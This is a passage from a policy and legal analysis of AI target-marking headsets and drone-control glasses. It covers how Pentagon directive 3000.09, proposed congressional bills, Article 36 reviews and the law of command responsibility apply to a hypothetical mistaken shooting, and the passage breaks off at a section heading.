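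Glasses that pass strike orders to an armed drone are easier to classify, because the drone is a weapon and the glasses help control it. If the soldier selects one howitzer for the drone to attack, the system is semi-autonomous. If the soldier says, "Destroy any guns in those woods," and the drone chooses which to attack, the system is autonomous and needs senior approval. A soldier can therefore go beyond what the Pentagon has approved by changing a few words in a spoken order.

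Putting an AI agent between the soldier and the drones does not avoid this. The directive defines an operator as a person, so if only the agent has chosen a target, no operator has selected it. The system remains semi-autonomous only if the soldier chooses or confirms the target. The directive does not cover an unarmed scouting drone, even if the soldier orders a strike because of its mistaken detection. If the glasses only send a request to a human gun crew, they raise the same difficulty as the headset.

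A sight that times the shot, such as SMASH, is the clearest case of a semi-autonomous system. It is attached to a rifle, the soldier selects the target, and the policy lists "timing of when to fire" as a semi-autonomous function.

| Device and use | Covered by the directive? | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset that only marks targets | Arguable | Semi-autonomous, if covered | No |
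| Glasses that send a drone against one target the soldier picked | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Glasses that send a drone against any target of a certain type | Yes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sight that times the shot at a target the soldier picked | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No |

This result is odd because the definitions depend on who selects the target, and the headset influences that choice far more than the sight does. A soldier who has two seconds to decide and fires at whoever the detector has drawn a box around has in practice let the detector choose, but under the definitions the soldier selected the target.

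### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon's definitions became a public issue in early 2026 because of a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

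On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while keeping AI reliable and controllable and holding commanders accountable. The memorandum leaves the Pentagon to write the definitions and decide how much safety testing counts as an unnecessary barrier.

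A different clause may matter more for worn systems. The White House wants agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Anduril says it sends software updates to the field daily, so an official might have to decide every day whether a change is material. The clause mainly protects against companies disabling or altering a system against the government's wishes, so an official could approve an update without finding out whether the new detector works well.

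A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such an incident to turn a host country against US forces. Of his six questions, the one on friendly fire covered both weapons and targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which would include a headset's target cues. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

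As of early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive. It may have finished one without releasing it, but the latest public text is from 2023, so outsiders cannot tell how the update deals with headsets.

The Pentagon has been more open about its plans for a new headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a command for drones and robots to start work by October 2027.

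Better definitions would do little if developers ignored the rules attached to them. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets, and published the results in October. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

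Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring would let an army find out when a detector trained in one place had started to fail in another, and the directive already requires monitoring for weapons.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress could put its own rules into the annual defence bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would require the Pentagon to design and use the relevant systems so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is awkward because people exercise judgment or control but bear responsibility. A soldier could bear full responsibility while having almost no chance to notice that a box was wrong.

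The practical requirements listed by the Arms Control Association are more promising. Systems would have to

- let a person supervise them, intervene and take manual control,
- give that person adequate monitoring data,
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a headset, this could preserve the evidence that investigators would need after a shooting. If a soldier almost fired at a farmer because the headset drew a false box around him, the Army would also learn about the fault before anybody died. The testing work would fall to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

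The committee largely based its text on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, which seems to include the headset. But its exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that a headset is exempt.

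The bill's risk levels are also a poor fit for worn AI. An autonomous weapon goes in the higher of two levels if a failure would pose a moderate or high risk to human life. Other AI goes there if it uses protected personal data or if a failure would severely affect the military's ability to perform the mission. A headset could mark a civilian as armed, and the soldier could shoot her, without the mission failing. The headset might be more likely to be placed in the higher level for collecting heart-rate data than for the risk of that shooting.

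Under the same bill, each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A headset updated daily would receive almost 1,100 updates in that time. The bill requires tests of later changes, but the Pentagon would still have to prevent many small updates from adding up to a very different detector.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is more direct. It would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The examples include engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change", referring to the software used to plan strikes on Iran. The wording would also fit a headset that marks possible targets,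 whether or not it is part of a weapon.

Neither committee's wording is law. The House passed its bill in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate both released versions that day and still had differences to settle. Negotiators often rewrite or drop committee proposals, so the final law may differ from the June wording.

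### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Officials still tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, but the software that commands it may be what merges the sensor data, selects the target and determines when to strike. Rules that cover only the drone or missile would then exclude that software. The paper cites Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions and a software system called Delta helps coordinate them.

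CSIS wants the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from combat. A broader definition would bring the software into training, testing and doctrine while the military uses it for more tasks.

The proposal is less clear about software that only advises. Its formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would leave out a headset whose wearer decides whether to fire. But CSIS also says that, under the proposal, the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could include the headset, Maven and perhaps a map application that shows the wrong street. Rules that broad would be hard to apply, and officials might respond by exempting most of the software covered.

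Just Security favours keeping the present categories and clarifying the difficult cases. One is a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. In 20 minutes, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank there may be unable to determine whether it belonged to the formation the commander chose. A soldier who orders a strike through a pair of glasses could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

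The directive states that a general class of targets is not a specific target group, so it is clearer than Just Security implies when it suggests that the Pentagon's examples "could" rule out broad targets such as any armoured vehicle. The directive does leave a gap in the case of the scattered formation, because the commander chose particular tanks and the drones then lost track of them.

The two proposals are more similar than their titles suggest. The Just Security proposal also calls for the update to address AI that advises commanders before anyone fires, and says it is unclear how such software is currently classified. They differ mainly on whether to widen the central definition or explain how the existing definitions apply.

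For worn systems, the House committee's approach is more useful than either alternative. A headset is not an autonomous weapon, because the soldier pulls the trigger, but treating it as ordinary electronics would ignore its influence on whom the soldier shoots. The Pentagon could instead create a category for software that recommends or marks targets. It could require realistic tests with soldiers, clear displays, saved records and a legal review, without needing three senior officials to approve every device.

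### Do weapon reviews reach a headset?

Most US allies have a separate legal duty to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article leaves the procedure to each state and does not require states to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but has reviewed its own weapons since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

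Whether a headset needs such a review depends partly on how a country defines a weapon, and these definitions have varied widely. A 2005 Australian defence instruction counted "targeting devices" as weapons, which would seem to include a headset that marks people. A 1979 US Army regulation, since replaced, limited weapon systems to components that directly injure people or damage property, which would exclude such a headset.

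Lawyers could also bring the headset under Article 36 review through the words "means or method". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that these reviews should extend to some AI that supports military decisions. That seems right for target cues, because an army that teaches soldiers to rely on the headset's identifications has changed how they choose whom to attack. Even if the headset is not a weapon, this change could reasonably count as a new method of warfare.

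A review probably would not ban the headset, because the legal test is whether soldiers can use it lawfully, and they can if they check the man before firing. The review would more likely approve it with conditions, such as a rule that a box alone never counts as positive identification. To set sensible conditions, the lawyers would need error rates for the places where soldiers will use the device. In the earlier example, the same detector was right about 83% of the people it marked on one street and 28% on a quieter one. A review based only on the 83% figure could approve rules that are much too loose for the quieter street.

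Software updates are a further problem, because Article 36 refers to "new" weapons and does not say when a change makes an old one new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to include existing weapons whose function they have altered. Adding facial recognition to a headset clearly alters its function, unlike fixing a spelling mistake in a menu. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 is harder to classify, because the headset does the same job as before but now draws a box around the man with the long object by the wall.

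Because lawyers cannot write a new opinion every day, they could approve limits, including the types of target the software may mark, the places where soldiers may use it and the highest acceptable rate of false boxes. Engineers would run each update on the same recorded scenes and send it back to the lawyers if it exceeded the limits or added a function. The Army would also need to retest the device with soldiers periodically, because recorded scenes can't show whether a new symbol makes people more likely to believe it.

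### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain relies less than the United States on defining autonomous weapons. Its 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, a rulebook for AI across defence, which covers a British headset with target recognition whether or not the headset is called a weapon. Britain must also carry out Article 36 reviews.

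NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. These principles also apply to more than weapons, but they are very general. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, and each country does its own legal reviews.

Australia's approach to autonomous weapons, described in a 2019 paper for talks at the United Nations, relies on a series of controls, from design, legal review and testing to training, orders and checks after an operation. That suits worn systems quite well, because bad orders can lead to misuse of a system that passed its tests. If the Australian army bought EagleEye, for example, its orders for a crowded town could limit the helmet's target cues even after its lawyers had approved the helmet.

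These differences matter most when allies fight together. A British soldier's headset might show a box that an American model produced from an American drone's video. British lawyers may have reviewed the headset without seeing test results for that model, and the Americans may have treated the drone as an unarmed platform outside Directive 3000.09. Before connecting the headset to the drone, the British would need the model's error rates, notice whenever the model changed, and a way to turn off its boxes.

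## A mistaken shooting under the law of command responsibility

A headset that has passed its weapon review will still sometimes mark the wrong person, and a soldier may kill that person. Different rules then apply to the soldier, the commander and the state. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that, as of May 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. The rules are therefore easiest to explain with a hypothetical case.

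### A hypothetical shooting

An infantry company has spent six weeks in a farming district, wearing headsets that mark armed people. Its country has joined both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The captain in command has received 22 reports of headsets marking unarmed people as armed, and most of those people were carrying tools. She forwarded the reports to her battalion but did not warn her soldiers or change their orders.

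At dusk, a soldier on patrol sees a box around a man 120 metres away. The man swings something long up to his shoulder. The soldier thinks he is about to shoot, and fires within two seconds. The man, a farmer with a hoe, dies.

A single death like this would almost certainly go to a national military court. The ICC concentrates on large-scale crimes and steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. Its definitions are still a useful guide, because many countries have copied them into their own law.

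### The soldier's mistake

Killing a civilian is not automatically a war crime. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. Similarly, Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

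The soldier meant to shoot the man but not to shoot a civilian. Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence only if it negates the mental element of the crime, and his mistake does. If the hoe had been a rifle, the shot would have been lawful. He could also plead self-defence, but nobody was attacking him, so that plea would depend on the same mistake.

Under Article 32, an honest mistake can negate intent even if it is unreasonable. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, since judges are less likely to accept that a soldier sincerely believed something absurd. National law can be stricter. US courts-martial accept an honest mistake as a defence to charges that require a specific intent, but for charges that require only general intent, they usually require the mistake to be reasonable as well.

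The soldier has a fairly good case that his mistake was reasonable. The light was poor, the man's movement looked threatening, and nobody had told the soldier about the false alarms. In the experiments on trust, even military participants sometimes followed a wrong label. A prosecutor would answer that a man alone in a field with a long tool is an ordinary sight in a farming district.

The soldier also had a duty to verify the target. Article 57 of the Protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which on an ordinary reading includes a soldier who decides alone to fire. Switzerland originally accepted this part of the article only for officers at battalion level and above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. In two seconds, the soldier could feasibly do little more than look again. If he had been safe behind a wall, he could have watched for longer, and firing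 at once might have breached Article 57. Even then, that breach alone would not have been a war crime, because neither treaty lists failure to verify as one.

### How careless a shot has to be

Courts disagree about how much carelessness turns a mistaken killing into a crime. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) found considerable support for punishing recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a serious risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross has held since its commentary on the Protocol that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The tribunal excluded negligence, which means failing to notice a risk a careful person would have noticed.

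If the soldier had learned in a briefing that only 28% of the boxes in this district were right, and then fired because of the box alone, he would have accepted a 72% chance of killing an unarmed person. A prosecutor applying the Galić standard would have a strong case. Hathaway and Khan note that the ICC's standard is stricter. The same shot might not be a war crime there, because a 72% chance may not amount to awareness that a civilian *will* die.

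An accurate briefing thus makes the soldier less likely to shoot the farmer and easier to convict if he does. That is a poor reason to withhold the briefing, but it means the soldier's criminal liability depends heavily on what his superiors chose to tell him.

### The captain's control and knowledge

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the captain is criminally responsible for her soldiers' crimes if

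- she had effective command and control over them,
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit such crimes,
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation,
- the crimes resulted from her failure to control her soldiers properly.

Control is the easiest element to prove. The captain gives the company its orders, can discipline soldiers who disobey and could tell them to switch off the target cues. She has no such control over the detector, which limits what she could have done about it but does not reduce her authority over the soldiers who wear it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes commanders in this position, who must answer for AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and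 cannot fully audit".

What a commander must have known to be guilty has been disputed since the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops massacred huge numbers of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita said that he had not ordered the killings or known about them, and that American attacks had wrecked his communications. A US military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945, and the Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the charge did not allege that Yamashita had taken part in the crimes, ordered them or even known of them. Lawyers still argue over whether the commission concluded that he must have known or punished him simply for being in command.

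The later treaties require more than rank to hold a commander responsible. The ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) gives the Protocol's test, which is whether superiors knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. This wording could favour a captain who never asked for reports over one who collected 22 of them. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard makes it harder for a commander to benefit from not asking.

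Unlike Yamashita, the captain had working communications and a file of warnings. The warnings were that the headsets were often wrong and that her soldiers might make honest mistakes, not that the soldiers were about to commit crimes. If she had received even one report of soldiers shooting at marked people without looking at them, a court could much more easily find that she knew or should have known that her soldiers were committing crimes.

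### What counts as a reasonable measure

The leading ICC case on the third element concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2018 its appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

The majority found seven errors in how the trial judges assessed Bemba's measures, according to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018). Several would matter to the captain. The trial judges paid too little attention to how hard it was for Bemba to investigate crimes committed in another country. They held his wish to protect his troops' reputation against him, although a measure can be reasonable whatever the motive. They blamed him for inquiries that achieved little simply because he had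 started them. They also judged his measures against many alleged crimes, when the appeal judges counted only one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging within the charges.

On this reasoning, the captain can argue that forwarding the reports was a genuine measure, and that a court cannot fault her merely because the battalion did nothing. The argument would be weak because, unlike a remote commander in another country, she could have warned her soldiers at the next morning's briefing or told them to turn off the cues at dusk. She needed neither the battalion's permission nor a software update to do either.

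The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction and called the majority's analysis "deeply flawed". They pointed out that Bemba had not shown that he tried to investigate and found it impossible. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* includes an expert argument that the judgment erodes the foundations of command responsibility. It is hard to predict how far later courts will follow the judgment, because the majority was narrow and three judges wrote separately on other points.

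### Without a crime, there is no command responsibility

The captain is not liable under Article 28, however careless she was. The article makes commanders responsible for *crimes* committed by their forces, and the soldier's honest mistake was not a crime. A court would therefore not need to consider what measures she took.

Perversely, her silence about the false alarms helps to clear her of command responsibility. It made the soldier's mistake more reasonable, which helps to clear him, and if he is cleared, so is she. If she had warned him and he had fired on the box anyway, he might have committed a crime, but she would have taken a reasonable measure to prevent it.

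Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists the need for an underlying crime among the obstacles to holding commanders responsible for fully autonomous weapons. A robot cannot form criminal intent, so its commander has no guilty subordinate. The same problem arises when an error in the headset's software leads a soldier to shoot someone by mistake, because the soldier also lacks criminal intent.

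*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" for which commanders can be responsible. The comparison is useful in one respect, since a captain who kept receiving complaints about a human scout would be expected to supervise or replace him. But the headset did not commit a crime either. To convict the captain, a court would have to accept something like a subordinate's harmful error in place of a subordinate's crime, which would create a new offence.

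The Protocol offers a narrower basis for holding the captain responsible. Article 86 refers to a subordinate's "breach" rather than a crime, and provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility". If the soldier could feasibly have checked the target and did not, he breached Article 57, and the captain might face discipline for failing to prevent it. Article 87 also requires commanders to prevent breaches and make sure their soldiers know their obligations. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* stresses that these duties are separate from criminal responsibility under the Rome Statute, so a commander can violate them without committing a war crime.

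### When liability returns

Small changes to the facts can make the soldier, the captain or both of them criminally liable.

| Change to the facts | Soldier | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| None | No war crime if the mistake was honest | No command responsibility, but possible breach of her own duties |
| He recognises the hoe and fires anyway | War crime | Liable if she had grounds to expect such crimes and did not act |
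| He knows most boxes are false and fires on the box alone | Probably a war crime under the Galić standard, doubtful at the ICC | Liable if that is a crime and she knew of the practice but allowed it |
| She orders soldiers to shoot everyone marked, knowing most are unarmed | Depends on what he knew | Probably liable for her own crime |
| She knows the man is a farmer and orders the soldier to shoot him | No war crime if he honestly believes the box | Liable for her own crime |

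The last two rows don't rely on command responsibility. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", even if the other person is not criminally responsible. The soldier's innocence would therefore not protect a captain who deliberately used the soldier's mistake to kill a farmer.

The order to shoot everyone marked also shows that a commander can be more certain than a soldier that unarmed people will be killed. A soldier who fires once may hit an armed man. If the company shoots ten marked people and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are armed is 0.28 to the tenth power, or about three in a million. The captain can be practically certain that her order will kill unarmed people, even though she can't say which ones. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the judges that she intended to attack civilians rather than fighters,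 but it would be hard to deny that she was aware unarmed people would be killed.

An order to "shoot anyone with a box" would not necessarily excuse the soldier. Article 33 excuses him only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier who believes the boxes are almost always right may think the order is lawful, but one who has seen them appear around farmers for six weeks should not.

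### The Kunduz hospital strike

The closest real comparison is an attack that did not involve AI. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Hathaway and Khan put the death toll at 42 staff and patients.

The gunship was supporting US special forces working with Afghan troops. Its intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres from the hospital. The targeting system had directed the crew to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received and settled on the hospital. According to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016), one crew member identified the right site, but the aircraft was redirected to the hospital.

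US investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence. CENTCOM (2016), which released the inquiry, reported that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. The investigators attributed the strike to human error, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, and also cited fatigue and the pace of operations. The ground commander had justified the strike as self-defence. Investigators called it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*.

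The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But the inquiry did not find a war crime, and CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". That explanation is too simple if recklessness can be enough for a war crime, as the Galić judges held. Whether anyone at Kunduz was reckless depends on whether they recognised the risk and carried on. The crew member on the aircraft made the correct identification, but that does not prove that the others consciously ignored it.

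Sixteen service members, including a general, faced possible administrative or disciplinary action. The penalties included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Commanders also sent five people out of Afghanistan and ordered reviews of three aircrew members' flight certification. A reprimand can end a military career, but nobody faced criminal charges. Courthouse News reports that MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, found it incomprehensible that US forces had not called off the attack, and that Amnesty International questioned the Pentagon's record of policing itself.

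The outcome of the Kunduz case suggests that the soldier in the hypothetical case would probably avoid prosecution in the United States. He had two seconds to decide, while the gunship crew had much longer and were not being shot at from the hospital. The captain might receive a reprimand or lose her command. The US military also responded to Kunduz with changes that could prevent another such strike, including loading the list of protected sites into aircraft before take-off and retraining more than 9,000 personnel. An army could likewise respond to the farmer's death by fixing the detector and the briefing, without convicting anybody.

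### The captain's own negligence

Command responsibility is only one way to hold the captain to account. Military law can also punish her for her own failures, whether or not the soldier committed a crime. A US court-martial, for example, can convict an officer of dereliction for neglecting a duty she knew or reasonably should have known about. It can also convict her of negligent homicide if her ordinary negligence causes a death, while involuntary manslaughter requires more serious negligence.

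Dereliction fits the hypothetical case best because the captain knew of a dangerous fault in her company's equipment and did not tell the people using it. Her lawyer would ask which order or regulation required her to pass on the reports. If none did, a prosecutor would have to rely on her general duty to look after her soldiers and take precautions for civilians. An army could make the charge much easier to prove by giving commanders an explicit duty to warn.

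Homicide would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that a warning would probably have saved the farmer. Even a well-briefed soldier might have fired at a figure who seemed to be shouldering a rifle.

The captain may also have breached her own duty of precaution. If she planned the patrol and expected it to use target cues, she arguably helped to choose the means of attack, and Article 57 required her to take feasible precautions when choosing it. This argument is weaker because she planned a patrol, not an attack on this man. The duty would apply much more clearly if she had ordered soldiers with the same headsets to raid a farmhouse.

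Bo expects criminal law to put more weight on omissions and foreseeable risks, because AI leaves people with more supervising to do. That approach would fit the captain's case. But Bo also warns against putting responsibility on whoever is closest to the machine. After some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. The soldier is in a similar position, and the captain could be too if the battalion knew about the fault and told her to keep using the headsets.

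### The state

The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each side responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation for violations where the case demands it. The Rome Statute does not change this responsibility. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state is always responsible for an autonomous weapon through the commander who authorises its use.

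This removes much of the difficulty of divided knowledge. Suppose the captain knew of 22 false alarms, the battalion knew that other companies had similar problems, and the procurement office knew that the developer had lowered the confidence threshold. Each person might have a defence, but they all acted for the same state.

A claimant must still identify a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as one. Hathaway and Khan offer a better target for a claim than a single shooting, namely the military system that produces such mistakes. They draw on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties and conclude that many errors were the predictable result of a system in which the military learned too little from earlier ones. They argue that states have a legal obligation to correct such systems, and that convicting more individuals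 would do little to reduce the errors. Their article does not examine AI, but it raises the question of whether a state must find and fix the faults in its AI systems.

Such a duty would suit the headset well, because an army can measure how often the boxes are wrong even though it cannot promise that none ever will be. The 22 reports from one company in six weeks should have led someone to measure this. The farmer's family would still struggle to enforce the duty, since international law generally gives the claim to their state, and that state's government may prefer not to bring it if the soldiers are its allies.

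### Developers and integrators

The headset's developers could be criminally liable only in unusual cases. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that sells an inaccurate detector does not do so for the purpose of having soldiers shoot farmers. In the base case, there is also no crime to assist. Bo asks when programmers or the officials who conduct weapon reviews could be criminally responsible, but the question is unsettled.

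US law gives military suppliers strong protection from civil lawsuits. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition gives the maker a reason to disclose the headset's false-alarm rates. Its defence would be much weaker if it had hidden poor test results than if the government had read them before buying the headset.

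The people who fit the system into the army's equipment, training and routines work between the developer and the soldier. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls them integrators and argues that they are often overlooked because people tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error" when something goes wrong. The article concerns AI advice on whether to start a war, but the point applies equally well here. Integrators should tell developers that farmers in the district carry long tools at dusk, and should make sure that soldiers understand what a box means. They would also be the obvious people to receive the captain's 22 reports.

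These duties would prevent more deaths than a later prosecution, but each must be assigned to a named person. If a contract makes the army responsible for reporting faults and the company for fixing them, but does not assign anyone to decide whether to suspend the cues in the meantime, the headsets will stay on even if everyone does their job.

AI companies' limits on military use may not help. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that these "red lines" set a low bar because they focus on fully autonomous weapons, while the companies help build tools that identify and prioritise targets for people. A company could keep a promise never to build a weapon that fires by itself and still supply the detector that marked the farmer.

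### Crootof's war torts

In *War torts*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) argued that nobody should face criminal liability for an autonomous weapon's violation unless a person acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposed instead that states be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons. The proposal borrows from tort law, under which people pay for harm they cause without necessarily being criminals.

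That version would probably not help the farmer's family, because the headset is not an autonomous weapon and the soldier may not have committed a serious violation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to both lawful and unlawful acts. The proposal responds to what Crootof calls the law's "built-in accountability gap", in which no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. The family would need to show that the soldier killed the farmer, but not that anyone was at fault.

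Large payments for mistaken killings could also give armies a financial reason to fix their headsets. After Kunduz, the United States paid between $3,000 and $6,000 to each of an estimated 170 people who were killed, injured or otherwise affected, according to Stars and Stripes. At $6,000 a death, ten mistaken killings a year would cost an army $60,000, far less than improving a detector would. At $500,000 a death, they would cost $5 million, and a $3 million repair that prevented most of them would pay for itself within a year.

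States would have to agree to an international compensation system, and those that fight most often would expect to pay most. Investigators would also need to establish who killed whom in places that may still be under fire. There is a real danger, which some critics would raise, that a fixed price makes civilian deaths easier to accept, but present payments already put a very low price on these deaths. The case for compensation is strong even if an international system is unlikely to arrive soon, and a single state could adopt a more generous scheme without waiting for a treaty.

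### Whether existing law is enough

There is a good case that the law needs no new crime for headsets. A soldier who honestly mistakes a hoe for a rifle through binoculars is not a war criminal, and neither is one who makes the same mistake because his headset showed a false target box. Under existing law, the captain can face a dereliction charge, the state can be responsible for its forces' violations, and both must take precautions. Lawfare similarly blames the Minab school strike on a flawed process for choosing targets and argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm.

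Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whose views Bo disputes, adds that accidents and honest mistakes already go unpunished when humans fight without AI. He argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. He also expects such weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

The comparison is harder for headsets, where a person and a machine produce the error together. Suppose soldiers without headsets mistakenly kill ten civilians, and three of the killings are reckless enough to prosecute. With headsets they kill six, all through honest reliance on false boxes. The number of deaths for which nobody is criminally liable falls from seven to six, so the gap shrinks by Heller's measure. But the share of deaths that a court could punish falls from 30% to zero. Most people would still choose the headsets, because four more civilians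 survive. They would have much less reason to if the army had no evidence that deaths had fallen.

Bo replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that armies rarely have the statistics on human error needed to show that a machine does better. Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that focusing on the human in the loop diverts attention from earlier stages such as data preparation. If courts examine only the two seconds before the soldier fired, they will miss the decisions about training data, thresholds and warnings.

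Existing law can deal with most of those decisions, but somebody has to apply it. The Kunduz inquiry was thorough and identified breaches of the law of armed conflict, but no one was criminally charged. The farmer's case would probably leave investigators with much less evidence, and a new offence would not solve that problem. It would be easier to hold the captain responsible under existing law if her orders had required her to warn her soldiers and a record showed whether she did.

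## Unit procedures and the commander who can see what each soldier sees

An army could write the captain's duty to warn into a unit's standing operating procedures, its written drills for routine tasks. No army appears to have published such drills for target cues on a worn display. The most detailed public draft is in the 2026 article on The Cove about commanders who must answer for AI recommendations they cannot fully audit. The article proposes five procedures as "exemplars only". They are one author's suggestions for units to try, not Australian doctrine, which, according to the article, has yet to set a standard for such decisions.

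They were written for a targeting board, where staff review targets and a commander authorises strikes. In the article's example, a commander at a coalition headquarters receives a recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. A soldier on foot patrol may have only two seconds to decide and no legal officer to consult.

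### The five Australian drafts on patrol

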